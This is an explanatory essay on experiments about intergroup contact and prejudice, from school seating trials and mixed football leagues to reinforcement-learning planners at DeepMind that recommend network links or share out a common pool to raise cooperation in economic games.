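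Some well-designed programmes had no measurable effect. *Rearranging the Desk Chairs*, by Elwert and colleagues, describes the Hungarian seating trial on ethnicity, which covered 2,395 pupils in 39 schools. Several hundred hours of contact had no detectable effect on discrimination against Roma, a large and often poor minority in Hungary. The share of Roma pupils in a year group did not affect discrimination either, though Lowe notes that a larger share led to more friendships between the ethnic groups.

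Elwert and colleagues conclude that contact may make no difference in many everyday settings. One reason, suggested by the factory experiment, may be that sharing a desk resembles a low-dependency task. Pupils at the same desk may chat or share a textbook, but each does their own work and gets their own mark.

A shared activity is not enough by itself, though. Zhou and Lyall studied an Afghan vocational course that brought locals and migrants together for over 300 hours. The course did not change what locals thought of migrants or how they treated them, and the estimates were precise enough to make a sizeable effect unlikely. Lowe wonders whether people have to enjoy the activity, as boys at a summer camp presumably do.

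Mixed classes in Lebanon had more worrying results. Political rhetoric there portrays Syrian refugees as a threat, and Mousa and colleagues worked with a local charity, Amel, to test whether contact would help. According to *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration*, a summary by the research non-profit Innovations for Poverty Action, almost 900 young people aged 12 to 17 attended weekly two-hour sessions. A lottery decided whether their class mixed Lebanese and Syrians, and whether it followed a curriculum on empathy or one on health and nutrition.

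Accounts of the results differ. Lowe, citing a 2024 version of the study, reports that pupils from mixed classes held less prejudiced attitudes two weeks afterwards but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that contact did not reduce prejudice but improved pupils' knowledge of how to handle personal conflicts and their confidence in doing so. In both accounts, mixed classes did not make pupils keener to attend such events. The empathy lessons modestly reduced prejudice among Lebanese pupils in single-nationality classes. Results were worst when mixed classes took the lessons, perhaps because Lebanese pupils felt threatened when asked to empathise with Syrians in the same room.

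The drop in attendance in Lebanon came from the Lebanese, the dominant group, just as the unwillingness to play with strangers at the Indian camps came from the Hindus. Mousa and colleagues suggest that people who have spent weeks with the other group may want a break from it. If so, the harm might fade. If they feel threatened, the problem is more serious, because more contact would strengthen that feeling. Dominant groups do not always react badly, since only the Hindu factory workers' attitudes improved. Still, Lowe's model predicts a one-in-four risk of negative effects even for programmes that meet all of Allport's conditions.

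Single-group classes, which researchers use as a comparison for mixed classes, can themselves increase discrimination. Scacco and Warren randomly assigned Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria to a 16-week vocational course, in mixed or single-religion classes, or to a control group that took no course. Four to six weeks after the course ended, the men played a dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to give away. Lowe reports that men from single-religion classes discriminated substantially more against the other religion than the control group did.

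Men from single-religion classes gave more to both religions than the control group did, but the increase was larger for their own. Suppose the control group gives 20 units to its own religion and 15 to the other, and the single-religion classes give 30 and 18. The other religion receives more, but the gap grows from 5 to 12. Whether the classes made relations worse depends on whether one cares more about how much people receive or about equal treatment.

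This affects how to read the experiments that compare mixed groups with single-group ones. The effect of a programme compared with doing nothing breaks down as follows:

(mixed − no programme) = (mixed − single-group) + (single-group − no programme)

If single-group classes increase hostility by 0.1σ and mixed classes leave it unchanged, mixed classes will look 0.1σ better in the first comparison on the right, although they are no better than no programme. That comparison is the relevant one for a school that must teach children in some kind of class, but a town considering a new youth club should use the comparison with no programme.

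The Nigerian result seems to be unusual. In the five experiments with both single-group contact and a no-programme control group, Lowe found that single-group contact had an average effect of 0.03σ towards less prejudice, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.13σ. Men in Lowe's single-caste cricket teams also became more trusting, but their trust in other castes rose as much as their trust in their own.

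What people talk about may also matter. Webb found that participants in Chennai, India, were 32 per cent less likely to hire a transgender worker than another worker for a grocery delivery. When Webb had them discuss the choice with two neighbours they knew, the discrimination disappeared, because most of what the neighbours said favoured the transgender workers. Broockman and Kalla found that doorstep conversations in Florida, in which canvassers asked people to consider a transgender person's point of view, increased tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4σ. Lowe reanalysed their data and found that having a transgender canvasser had an effect of 0.1σ at the first follow-up and none later. In three later experiments, conversation had about half the effect it had in Florida. These results still suggest that designers should think at least as much about what people discuss as about who takes part.

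### Why meeting all four conditions did not raise the average

The experiments that randomised Allport's conditions mostly support them, though none randomised the support of authorities. Contact between teammates worked better than contact between opponents, and contact between equals lasted longer. Working closely together improved attitudes more than working side by side, but team pay was no better than individual pay. However, the 14 in-person experiments in Lowe's collection that met all four conditions had a slightly smaller average effect than the collection as a whole.

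Part of the explanation is that the 14 experiments differ from the rest in many ways besides Allport's conditions. For example, researchers who take care to meet every condition may also choose harder conflicts. An experiment that randomises one condition avoids this problem because it compares the same kind of people in the same place. The comparison across experiments is also biased against the 14 because some of the others took place online, where effects were about 0.25σ larger.

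The comparison is also too weak to show much. Most of the experiments met most of the conditions, so it compares contact that meets all four with contact that often meets three. It also covers only 25 experiments on clean contact. The standard error of their average is about 0.03σ, which implies that a single result typically differs from the average by 0.03 × √25 = 0.15σ. The standard error of the difference between 14 experiments and the other 11 is then about 0.15 × √(1/14 + 1/11) = 0.06σ, so the 14 would have had to do better by 0.12σ for the difference to be significant. Meeting the last condition or two could therefore double the average effect of contact, and this comparison would probably miss it.

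The randomised tests have weaknesses too. There are only a few, and some compare extremes. Making people opponents instead of teammates is a much bigger change than most organisers would consider. In the Mexican experiment, one effect lasted and the other faded, but that does not by itself prove the two differ, because a small gap in results can leave one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it.

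The most important reason may be that the two sets of evidence measure different things. The clearest result from the cricket leagues concerns whom players wanted on their team, while 85 per cent of the effects in Lowe's average for clean contact concern the other group in general. Good conditions could help people get on better with those they meet without changing what they think of the rest of the other group.

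Finseraas and Kotsadam studied recruits whom the Norwegian army had randomly assigned to shared rooms for eight weeks of training. They argue that barracks meet all of Allport's conditions, since soldiers have the same rank and goals, have to cooperate, and live under an authority that enforces the rules. Soldiers who shared a room with someone from an ethnic minority came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, which they could observe every day. They did not change their minds about whether immigrants should have the same welfare rights or whether immigration makes Norway a better place to live, and a room-mate's behaviour provides little evidence about either.

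## Whether the change spreads to the whole group and lasts

A Norwegian recruit who comes to respect the work of the immigrant in the next bunk has changed his mind about one man, and perhaps about how hard immigrants work in general. A mayor who wants a less hostile town hopes that the recruit will also treat other immigrants better, that his brother at home will become less hostile too, and that both changes will last after the recruit leaves the barracks. Contact can produce one of these effects without the others, so researchers have to measure each separately.

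### From team-mates to strangers

In June 2014 the armed group Islamic State (ISIS) captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and drove about 100,000 Christians into Iraqi Kurdistan overnight. Many of them believe that their Muslim neighbours were complicit. For *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian football teams for two-month leagues. Each team received three extra players, and a lottery decided whether they were Christian or Muslim. ISIS had displaced the Muslim newcomers too, so the Christian players did not have to fear that a team-mate had collaborated with it.

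Six months after the leagues ended, Christians from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely than Christians from unmixed teams to train with Muslims at least once a week. They were also 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to sign up for a mixed team next season. Habit explains only some of the training, because 15 per cent of the mixed teams had recruited more Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood.

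Mousa then looked for changes away from football. Every player got an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away by car, and an invitation to a mixed dinner with dancing. Players could also give the $1 they earned for a survey either to a Christian organisation, usually their church, or to a neutral charity that served both religions. Mousa could not detect any difference between players from mixed teams and the rest in any of these three choices. The mixed teams also did not change how comfortable Christians felt with Muslim neighbours, or how much they blamed Muslim civilians for what had happened to them.

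Mousa points out that a trip to Mosul takes petrol, time and nerve, while a vote for a fellow player takes almost nothing. That could explain part of the gap between the two results, but players' choice of charity and survey answers did not change either, and those are just as easy as voting. In one unplanned analysis, men on mixed teams that reached the final did become more tolerant towards Muslim strangers. Only a few teams in a league can reach the final, but a designer could choose a task that everyone succeeds at together, such as pulling a stalled truck.

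Lowe found the same pattern across the preregistered trials by comparing different outcomes of the same experiment, which kept the people and the programme constant. Effects on outcomes about the outgroup as a whole were 0.14 to 0.2σ smaller than effects on outcomes that could include the people participants had met, such as their number of outgroup friends. Effects of the second kind averaged 0.12σ for clean contact and 0.17σ for bundled contact, so the gap is about as large as the effect itself. The estimate is based on twelve comparisons, six of each type, and the two kinds of outcome may differ in other ways, as the vote and the drive to Mosul did.

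A better measurement would change only the recipient. Scacco and Warren came close in Nigeria, where men played the dictator game sometimes with a classmate and sometimes with a stranger. After sixteen weeks their prejudice had not changed, but men from the mixed classes discriminated less than men from the single-religion ones. Lowe suggests extending the range of recipients to include a teammate, a player from another team, a villager who took no part, and members of the outgroup elsewhere in the country and abroad, which would show where the change stops. In the cricket leagues the change seems to have stopped at the edge of the village, since players made friends and traded with men of other castes outside their own team but within their local network.

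### What one person can teach about a group

Even a perfectly reasonable person should learn more about a partner than about the partner's group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Hindu is unsure how reliable Muslims are on average, and that his uncertainty has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of 1. Individual Muslims vary around their group's average with variance 1, and each man's work varies from day to day with variance 1. After six days with the same partner, the daily variation has mostly averaged out, but the partner may still differ from the group's average. As an estimate of that average, those six days have an error variance of 1 + 1/6 = 1.17. Six days with six different partners have an error variance of (1 + 1)/6 = 0.33, because the differences between partners average out too.

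A Bayesian, meaning someone who weighs new evidence against earlier beliefs according to how precise each is, moves towards the evidence by this fraction:

prior variance / (prior variance + variance of the evidence)

With one partner, the Hindu's opinion of Muslims moves 1/2.17 = 46 per cent of the way from his old opinion to what he has seen, while his opinion of that partner moves 2/(2 + 1/6) = 92 per cent of the way. With six partners, his opinion of Muslims moves 1/1.33 = 75 per cent of the way. Some of the failure to generalise may therefore be good reasoning from a small sample. The rest may be what psychologists call subtyping, in which people protect a stereotype by treating a pleasant Muslim partner as an exception.

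For *Learning About Outgroups* (2024), Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues set up a factory in India where men worked in pairs on joint tasks. Some Hindu men worked with the same Muslim man for six days, and others with a different Muslim man each day. Those who kept the same partner formed stronger social and economic ties with him. Only those with a new partner each day corrected their false beliefs about Muslims they had not met. Neither arrangement changed how the Hindu men behaved towards Muslims in general.

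Rotating partners teaches people more about the other group, but in Ghosh's account of the bakery, Muslims had a reason to work hard for sceptical Hindu colleagues only because the teams stayed together. A designer could start with stable teams and rotate partners later, though these experiments did not test that order.

### Group labels

A designer also chooses how much people notice each other's group. Lowe sets out three views among psychologists. Brewer and Miller held that the change spreads best when the labels fade and people deal with each other as individuals, because this weakens the habit of sorting people into categories. Hewstone and Brown argued instead that the labels should stay visible and the people should seem typical of their group, because if a Christian never thinks of his goalkeeper as a Muslim, the goalkeeper's good qualities cannot improve his view of Muslims. Gaertner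 and Dovidio proposed emphasising a larger shared identity, such as the club or the nation, so that former outsiders become insiders.

Anyone who builds a service to pair strangers has to choose between these views, because a profile either shows a surname, photograph or political party, or leaves it out. The evidence does not settle the choice. Alrababa'h and colleagues found some support for typicality when they prompted British football fans to think of the player Mohamed Salah as typical of Muslims. Many recent contact experiments, including Lowe's cricket leagues, avoided drawing attention to group membership so that participants would not guess the hypothesis and adjust their answers. If Hewstone and Brown are right, that precaution reduced the effect the researchers were looking for. But if profiles showed group membership, people would generalize from a bad meeting to the whole group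 as readily as from a good one.

Players from mixed teams in Mousa's leagues scored 0.43σ higher on an index of national unity, mainly because more of them called ethnic and religious divisions arbitrary. But they were no more comfortable with having a Muslim neighbor. People can apparently accept that they are all Iraqis without changing their views of particular groups.

Lowe questions whether generalisation is always the right aim. People tend to overestimate how alike members of an outgroup are, which leads them to generalise too much from every encounter, good or bad. Contact might help most by teaching them to generalise less. A survey that measures only warmth towards the group would miss that improvement.

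### People who took no part

Most residents of a divided town will never join a football league or a workshop. Psychologists have long thought that contact between the groups can still affect them through the extended contact effect, in which just knowing that someone in their own group has a close friend in the other improves their attitudes. Social norms may also change, as when a farmer sees his neighbours trading openly with herders and learns that he can do the same without being called a traitor.

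In Nigeria's Middle Belt, fighting over land between farmers and cattle herders killed 7,000 people between 2014 and 2019. Grady, Wolfe and colleagues (2023), in *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict*, studied 15 sites there, each with a farming and a herding community that had clashed fatally within the past year. A lottery gave ten sites an 18-month programme run by the aid organisation Mercy Corps. Each formed a committee of about 16 people, half from each side, with around $2,000 for quick projects such as market stalls and $25,000 for something larger. Every committee chose to build a borehole, because polluted water was the main complaint. Mercy Corps also trained the leaders in mediation and held public forums on the causes of the conflict.

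Grady and colleagues surveyed about 50 randomly chosen residents of each community before the programme and a fresh sample after it. The great majority of those surveyed in the ten programme sites had not taken part. Compared with residents of the five control sites, they had better attitudes to the other group, felt physically safer and reported more contact with it. Observers in the markets also recorded more mixing. In exploratory analyses, people who had only lived near the programme changed about as much in their attitudes and sense of safety as those who had joined in, but their behaviour changed less. Grady and colleagues think the programme worked by changing norms, and that its length and visibility helped.

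This result supports the worry that trials understate a programme's effect when they compare participants with their own neighbours. If a programme improves participants' attitudes by 0.15σ and their neighbours' by 0.10σ, the trial will show only the 0.05σ difference, and readers will conclude that the programme hardly works. In Nigeria, a comparison within the ten treated sites would have found almost no effect on attitudes. Lowe recommends randomly choosing which communities get a programme, then randomly choosing which of their residents take part, so that researchers can separate the effect on participants from the effect on their neighbours.

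There are several reasons to doubt the Nigerian study. Clean water and $27,000 could improve relations without contact, and the study cannot separate these effects. It had five control sites, so one bad raid could shift the comparison. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look only for improvement and so need weaker evidence to call it significant. All four researchers were working for Mercy Corps at the time. The programme also did not raise contributions in a public goods game, in which people decide how much to put into a fund that benefits everyone. *Does Peacebuilding Work in the Midst of Conflict?*, a summary of the programme, reports that contact and trust rose, or deteriorated less than in the control sites, while tension in the region continued. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be a slower decline, which is still worthwhile where people are being killed.

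Other evidence on bystanders is mixed. In a study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, Jensen randomly assigned Hindu job applicants in India a Hindu or a Muslim partner for call-centre training and placement. A year later, those with Muslim partners had warmer attitudes to Muslims, knew more about Islam and were more likely to say that Muslims faced discrimination. Their close friends and relatives had changed in the same direction, though less, without extra contact with Muslims. But when Mousa and colleagues surveyed the parents of the Lebanese and Syrian teenagers in their mixed classes, they found mostly no effect. Adults may pick up attitudes from a friend or spouse more readily than from a child.

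*Where you live matters more than who you know* reports survey evidence that the amount of contact in an area predicted reconciliation after war better than a person's own contact did, although peaceful areas may produce more of both contact and reconciliation. A trial of dialogue and health workshops for Nigerian farmers and herders is a stronger test of whole communities, covering 288 of them. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can Increased Contact and Dialogue Reduce Conflict Between Farmers and Herders* lists it as in progress.

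### How quickly the effects fade

The Norwegian army also randomised whether male recruits shared their rooms with women. Dahl and colleagues found that men who had lived with women for eight weeks held more egalitarian views afterwards, but that none of the effects remained six months later. Lowe estimates this contact at 1,344 hours, which counts every hour of the eight weeks, including sleep. A school programme or an app could not provide more, so long contact alone cannot make the effect last.

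Zhou and Lyall found that the Afghan vocational course had no effect on the locals, either when it ended or at least eight months later.

A ten-minute doorstep conversation in Florida did better than either. Broockman and Kalla followed the residents for three months, and those who had considered a transgender person's point of view were still more tolerant than those whose canvasser had talked about recycling. The canvasser's identity mattered far less, and Lowe's reanalysis of a later immigration experiment found that meeting an immigrant canvasser made attitudes slightly worse, by 0.05σ. Lowe's explanation is that people learn passively from contact, while these conversations made them reason about their own attitudes. That makes structured conversation a serious alternative to contact, or at least something a designer should add to it.

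Across Lowe's trials of clean contact, effects were 0.08σ larger when outcomes were measured on the same day as the contact, and each month of delay was associated with an effect about 0.02σ smaller. If the decline were steady, the average effect of 0.08σ would disappear in four months. This is a rough guide because only a minority of the experiments measured outcomes more than once. The decline did not appear for bundled programmes.

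How long the effects last varies a great deal between studies. Pakrashi and Saha, in *Don't judge a book by its cover*, put Hindus and Muslims together for a week of vocational training in India. A week later, prejudice had fallen on both sides, but after six months most of the gain had gone, except in the Hindus' attitudes to Muslims. Majumdar (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice and Support for Religious Nationalism Through Conversations on WhatsApp*, paired Hindus with Muslims for five days of chat. Two weeks later, the effect on Hindus' feelings about Muslims was about three-fifths of what it had been the day after the chats. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, strangers from opposing parties in the United States described their perfect day to each other. They became friendlier by enough to reverse roughly two decades of rising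 polarisation, but the effect had gone within three months.

American politics also provides the largest body of evidence on how these effects fade. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined 77 treatments from 25 published studies of partisan animosity, which is dislike and distrust of the other party. Some treatments were conversations, but most did not involve contact, such as corrections of false beliefs about opponents and calls for civility from party leaders. On average, the treatments improved feelings by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. According to *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, a summary from Westwood's university, Dartmouth, 75 per cent of that gain was lost after one week, which leaves about 1.4 points. At that rate, about 0.3 points would remain after two weeks, which is consistent with the finding that the effect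 had almost vanished by then.

These figures are easier to compare with the contact trials in standard deviations (σ). Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, found a standard deviation of 20.5 points on a similar animosity scale. On that basis, the average treatment effect starts at 5.4/20.5 = 0.26σ and falls to about 0.07σ in a week. "Vanished" means too small to detect, since a trial with 2,500 people in each of two groups would reliably detect only effects of about 0.08σ or more.

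Holliday and colleagues tested whether more treatment would strengthen or prolong the effect. They gave some of 3,500 respondents several treatments in one sitting, and in a second experiment, with more than 5,000 respondents, they repeated treatments over time. Neither approach made the effect substantially larger or longer-lasting. These results fit a temporary shift in mood or attention, which can grow only so much at once, better than they fit learning. If each treatment taught people something, a second, different lesson should add to the first.

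Keskintürk (2025), in *Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity*, similarly argues that people's political attitudes tend to stay close to a personal baseline formed early in life. A short treatment brings certain thoughts to mind just before the survey, and the old answers return when those thoughts fade. Keskintürk and Holliday and colleagues both conclude that lasting change has to come from politicians' incentives and from institutions. That seems right about brief messages, but Keskintürk goes too far in arguing that experiments cannot change dispositions. Jensen's experiment altered the working lives of call-centre workers, and their views of Muslims had changed a year later.

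Voelkel and colleagues would accept much of the criticism. They tested 25 treatments on 32,059 people, and 23 reduced animosity, by up to 10.5 points. Their aim was to learn which strategies have any effect, and they wrote that they were not looking for lasting effects from a single online exposure.

The effects of conversations with AI systems seem to fade in the same way. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats who chatted with a bot for five minutes about how Republicans think lost most of their new warmth within a week. A pooled analysis found 0.12σ remaining (0.02 to 0.23σ), concentrated among the more extreme partisans. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) likewise found that most effects of AI conversations did not persist.

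### What "durable" has meant

Researchers often call an effect durable after a fairly short follow-up. Broockman and Kalla used the word in the title of their Florida paper based on three months of follow-up. Of Lowe's 41 experiments, 11 measured outcomes only on the day the contact ended, including the Nigerian programme for farmers and herders. Six measured any outcomes six months or more afterwards. Only *Creating Cohesive Communities* (Ghosh, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) tracked outcomes for more than a year. Lowe reports that the gains in friendships between Hindus and Muslims from its Indian youth camps lasted in full.

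The changes that lasted six months or a year were mostly ties between particular people. The footballers still trained together and the campers still had their friends. Such ties can last because each training session or visit brings more contact, whereas nothing renews a warm feeling after a survey. The main exception is the workers in Jensen's study, who still had warmer attitudes to Muslims in general after a year, though some of them may still have been working beside their partners.

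No experiment described here followed people for several years or tested whether friendlier attitudes would survive a riot or a hostile election campaign. None kept a mixed workplace or online service running for years and then ended it. The failed booster shots do not show what would happen in that case, because repeating a short message is very different from seeing a colleague every day. A designer therefore has evidence of friendships that last about a year, but no comparable evidence that hostility towards a whole group stays lower after the designed environment ends.

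## How an AI system learns rules that raise cooperation

People designed every programme described so far. They fixed the teams, pay and timetable in advance, and often needed months to find out whether they had chosen well. After practising on millions of simulated rounds, an AI planner can adjust a group's environment in every round of a game. Researchers have mostly tested such planners in economic games, where players' choices determine how much real money they earn.

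In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues built a planner at Google DeepMind that suggests who should be connected to whom. It changes only the pairings, one of the four settings a designer can control.

### Sixteen players and their links

Sixteen strangers play online, and each has links to some of the others, who are that player's neighbours. In every round, a player either cooperates or defects, and the choice applies to all neighbours at once. Cooperating costs the player 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. For a player with n neighbours, m of whom cooperate, the payoffs are:

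cooperator: 0.10m − 0.05n

defector: 0.10m

With four cooperating neighbours, a cooperator nets 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 and a defector gets 0.40. Within a single round, defecting earns 0.05 more per neighbour, whatever the neighbours do, but if everyone defects, everyone gets nothing. A cooperator breaks even when half of the neighbours cooperate and loses 0.10 when only one of the four does. Cooperation in such games usually decays because people stop cooperating when they find themselves paying for defectors.

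After each round, the planner receives the whole network and everyone's latest choice. It then recommends links to form or break, and the players accept or refuse. The players do not know that there are 15 rounds, so they cannot plan to defect in the last one.

Cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector immediately lowers the group's total payoff. The link costs the cooperator 0.05 but gives the defector 0.10, so it adds 0.05 to the total. A link between two cooperators adds 0.05 to each, or 0.10 to the total. Cutting the link to a defector raises the total in the long run only if the cooperator would otherwise have stopped cooperating, or if the defector starts cooperating.

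### Practising on simulated players

The planner learns by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that uses a numerical reward and takes far more trials than people could provide. McKee and colleagues let each training run last up to 50 million rounds, equivalent to 3.3 million games. Sessions with human participants took 26.5 minutes on average, so 3.3 million sessions in a row would take almost 170 years.

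They therefore trained the planner on simulated players. To make these players realistic, they first ran the game with 560 people in 35 groups, under three schemes that needed no learning. Some groups had a fixed network. In others, software picked 30 per cent of the possible links at random each round and recommended reversing them. The remaining groups used a clustering rule that separated defectors from cooperators before linking cooperators to each other.

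McKee and colleagues fitted a formula to these people's choices. After the first round, a simulated player cooperates with this probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = β₀ + β₁ × (number of neighbours) + β₂ × (number who cooperate) + β₃ × (share who cooperate) + θ

The first line turns any number into a probability. A z of 0 gives 50 per cent, 2 gives 88 per cent and −2 gives 12 per cent. The β values are the same for every simulated player. Each player also has a personal disposition, θ, which the program draws at random from a bell curve, so some are more generous than others. Four further numbers give the chance that a player accepts a recommendation, depending on whether it is to make or break a link and whether the other person cooperated last time.

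The planner is a graph neural network, a neural network that takes a set of connected points as its input. It outputs a probability for each recommendation it could make and a forecast of the reward still to come. At the start both are arbitrary, and the planner recommends links at random. The simulated players accept or refuse, then cooperate or defect, and the planner gets a reward that combines the players' earnings with a measure of how good its recommendations are.

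The training algorithm then compares the outcome with the forecast. Suppose the forecast was 3.0 and the outcome was worth 3.4. The algorithm makes the recommendations that led to that outcome slightly more likely in similar situations and raises the forecast. If the outcome was worth only 2.6, it makes those recommendations slightly less likely and lowers the forecast. Over millions of rounds, the recommendations that tend to beat the forecast become more common. Engineers call this method advantage actor–critic, where the actor makes the recommendations and the critic makes the forecast.

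McKee and colleagues repeated the training 30 times from different random starting points. The runs converged on similar strategies, and the researchers chose one high-performing planner to test on people. The test was necessary because a planner can learn only the human behaviour built into the simulated players. If real people grew tired of being moved around, for example, the planner could not have learned this in training, because the formula above doesn't include it.

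### Results with real players

In the test, 208 new participants played in 13 groups with the trained planner. By the final round, 77.7 per cent were cooperating, compared with 42.8 per cent in the fixed networks, 57.0 per cent with random recommendations and 61.2 per cent with the clustering rule. Groups with the planner also earned more and shared the money more equally.

Groups across the four conditions started with an average cooperation rate of 69.5 per cent. Most of the 35-point gap between the planner and the fixed networks therefore comes from preventing a collapse in cooperation, and about 8 points come from raising it above that starting rate. The planner needed data from the other groups for its training, so its own groups must have played later, perhaps with slightly different volunteers. This weakens the comparison, but it could hardly explain a gap this wide.

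Players were free to refuse each of the planner's recommendations, though accepting one may not amount to consent. McKee and colleagues point out that people could be given more control, such as the option to leave the planner's influence altogether.

Most earlier schemes relied on ostracism, cutting defectors off from the benefits of other people's cooperation until defecting no longer left them better off. The planner was more lenient. It recommended making nearly every possible link between cooperators and breaking nearly every link between defectors. It suggested adding a missing link between a cooperator and a defector 58 per cent of the time, and breaking an existing one 50 per cent of the time. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with cooperators in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four.

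This produced a network with a dense core that was 97 per cent cooperators and a loose periphery that was 61 per cent defectors. A typical defector had a few neighbours, almost all of them cooperators, whereas a defector under the clustering rule was more likely to end up among other defectors.

On average, defectors earned at least as much as cooperators at every point in the planner's games, so people did not start cooperating because the planner had made defection unprofitable. McKee and colleagues suggest fairness and conformity as explanations, but they did not test which was responsible. Either would mean that people responded more to how those around them behaved than to their own earnings. A designer who considered only payoffs would have missed this strategy.

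### A rule that people can read

A neural network's strategy is hard to inspect, and the planner's might have worked for reasons unrelated to leniency. McKee and colleagues therefore wrote a simple rule that imitates the planner. It depends only on the round number and on whether the two players involved had cooperated. For example, the probability that the rule suggests breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector rises from 4.8 per cent in round one to 72.2 per cent in the last round.

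In 14 new groups totaling 224 people, the simple rule raised cooperation about as much as the neural network had. Two further tests showed that the planner did not succeed just by giving people more links. One scheme created about as many links as the planner, regardless of who had cooperated, and another created as many as it could. Cooperation fell under both schemes, fastest under the one that created the most links.

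Once researchers have the readable rule, they can switch off the neural network, publish the rule and let people argue about it. Training the network was still useful, because it led to a strategy that earlier work on ostracism had steered researchers away from.

### When introductions backfire

Software can have effects of this size without learning. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, used bots that followed fixed instructions. The payoffs were the same as in the DeepMind game, and groups of 16 people played for 30 rounds. Each person also had a link to one bot, which always cooperated. In each round, the bot offered its human neighbour the chance to make or break a link with another person, and the human could ignore the offer. Shirado and Christakis tested three ways of choosing these offers, with eight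 groups for each.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots in the group | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A random link to make or break | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to someone who had cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| The chance to cut a link to someone who had defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that made no offers had no real effect on the decline in cooperation, whether they always cooperated or copied their human neighbour's previous choice (tit-for-tat).

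The third row seems to contradict McKee and colleagues, because cooperation ended lowest with the friendliest bots, which introduced defectors to cooperators. The payoffs may explain this. A cooperator with four neighbours, three of whom cooperate, earns 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 a round. If a bot helps a defector link to her, her earnings fall to 0.05 and the share of her neighbours who cooperate drops from 75 to 60 per cent, while the defector gains 0.10. These bots never offered to cut a link, so defectors could keep linking to more cooperators and profiting from them.

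DeepMind's planner also linked defectors to cooperators, but it kept suggesting that other links be cut, and defectors continued to have few neighbours. Leniency seems to work when it comes with a limit on how many people a defector can exploit.

The mix of interventions can also change as a group improves. In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis put a single bot with five links into each of eight groups. If one of its neighbours defected, the bot replaced that person with a cooperator. If a neighbour cooperated, the bot suggested that they cut their link to any defector or, if they had no such link, offered to introduce them to another cooperator. Cooperation rose well above the level in groups without a bot. Later in the games, more than half of the bot's interventions were introductions, which had failed when bots made them indiscriminately from the start.

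The two experiments also produced different results for ostracism. McKee and colleagues modelled their clustering rule on the work of Shirado and Christakis, but cooperation fell to 61.2 per cent under that rule and rose to 79.4 per cent with the original bots. The original games lasted twice as long, used players from a different website and gave every player a bot neighbour that reliably cooperated. The original groups also happened to start with the lowest cooperation of any condition, which left more room for improvement. Neither figure is a reliable guide to a rule's effect in another setting.

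In the original experiment, cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors. That fits the usual incentive explanation, but the planner's games do not, so there may be more than one way to get a group to cooperate. The effect also held in a version Shirado and Christakis ran in which people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them, so the method did not depend on concealment, at least in this game.

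### Sharing out a common pool

A planner can also change what people receive. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (2025), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, also at DeepMind, had a planner manage a shared pool of resources for groups of four. The pool starts with 200 units, shown to players as flowers in a field. In each round, the planner decides how many flowers each player gets, and each player decides how many to return, keeping the rest as earnings. Whatever the players return grows by 40 per cent, but the pool cannot exceed 200 units, and the game ends if the pool is empty.

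If the planner hands out all 200 flowers equally, each player gets 50. To refill the pool, the group must return 200/1.4 ≈ 143 flowers, or about 36 each, which leaves each player with 14. A player who keeps all 50 does much better that round, but if the other three still return 36 each, the pool recovers to only about 150.

Koster and colleagues first tried simple policies. Equal shares reward free riders, and only 5 per cent of those games reached round 40 with all four players still receiving flowers. Sharing in proportion to what each player last returned is harsher, because a player who returns nothing gets nothing and so can never return anything again. With this policy, 60 per cent of games reached the end, but never with all four players.

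The training resembled McKee and colleagues' method, but the simulated players were neural networks trained to imitate several hundred earlier groups of people, and the planner had a memory, so it could take the history of a game into account. The planner was rewarded for the total that players kept over the whole game, whereas an earlier DeepMind planner had learned from players' votes.

With new human players, the planner's groups earned about two and a half times as much as groups with proportional shares, the best of the simple policies. They were also more equal, although the planner had no reward for equality. Their Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2, against just under 0.4 for proportional shares. The planner still failed in about a third of its games, which ran out of flowers before the end.

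The planner shared more equally when the pool was full and became stricter when it was low. When players returned nothing, it typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a more generous offer. As with the links in McKee and colleagues' game, the successful strategy used mild penalties that players could recover from. But Koster's players had less say, because they could not refuse the planner's allocation, only decide how much of it to return.

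Here too, the researchers distilled a simple rule. It gives each player a mix of an equal share, with weight w, and a proportional share, with weight 1 − w, where R is the number of flowers in the pool:

w = (R / 200)²²

With a full pool, w is 1 and everyone gets the same share. At 190 flowers, w is 0.95²² ≈ 0.32, and at 150 it is about 0.002, which makes the shares almost entirely proportional to contributions. The rule therefore favors contributors until the pool has nearly recovered, and only then gives non-contributors a share large enough to matter.

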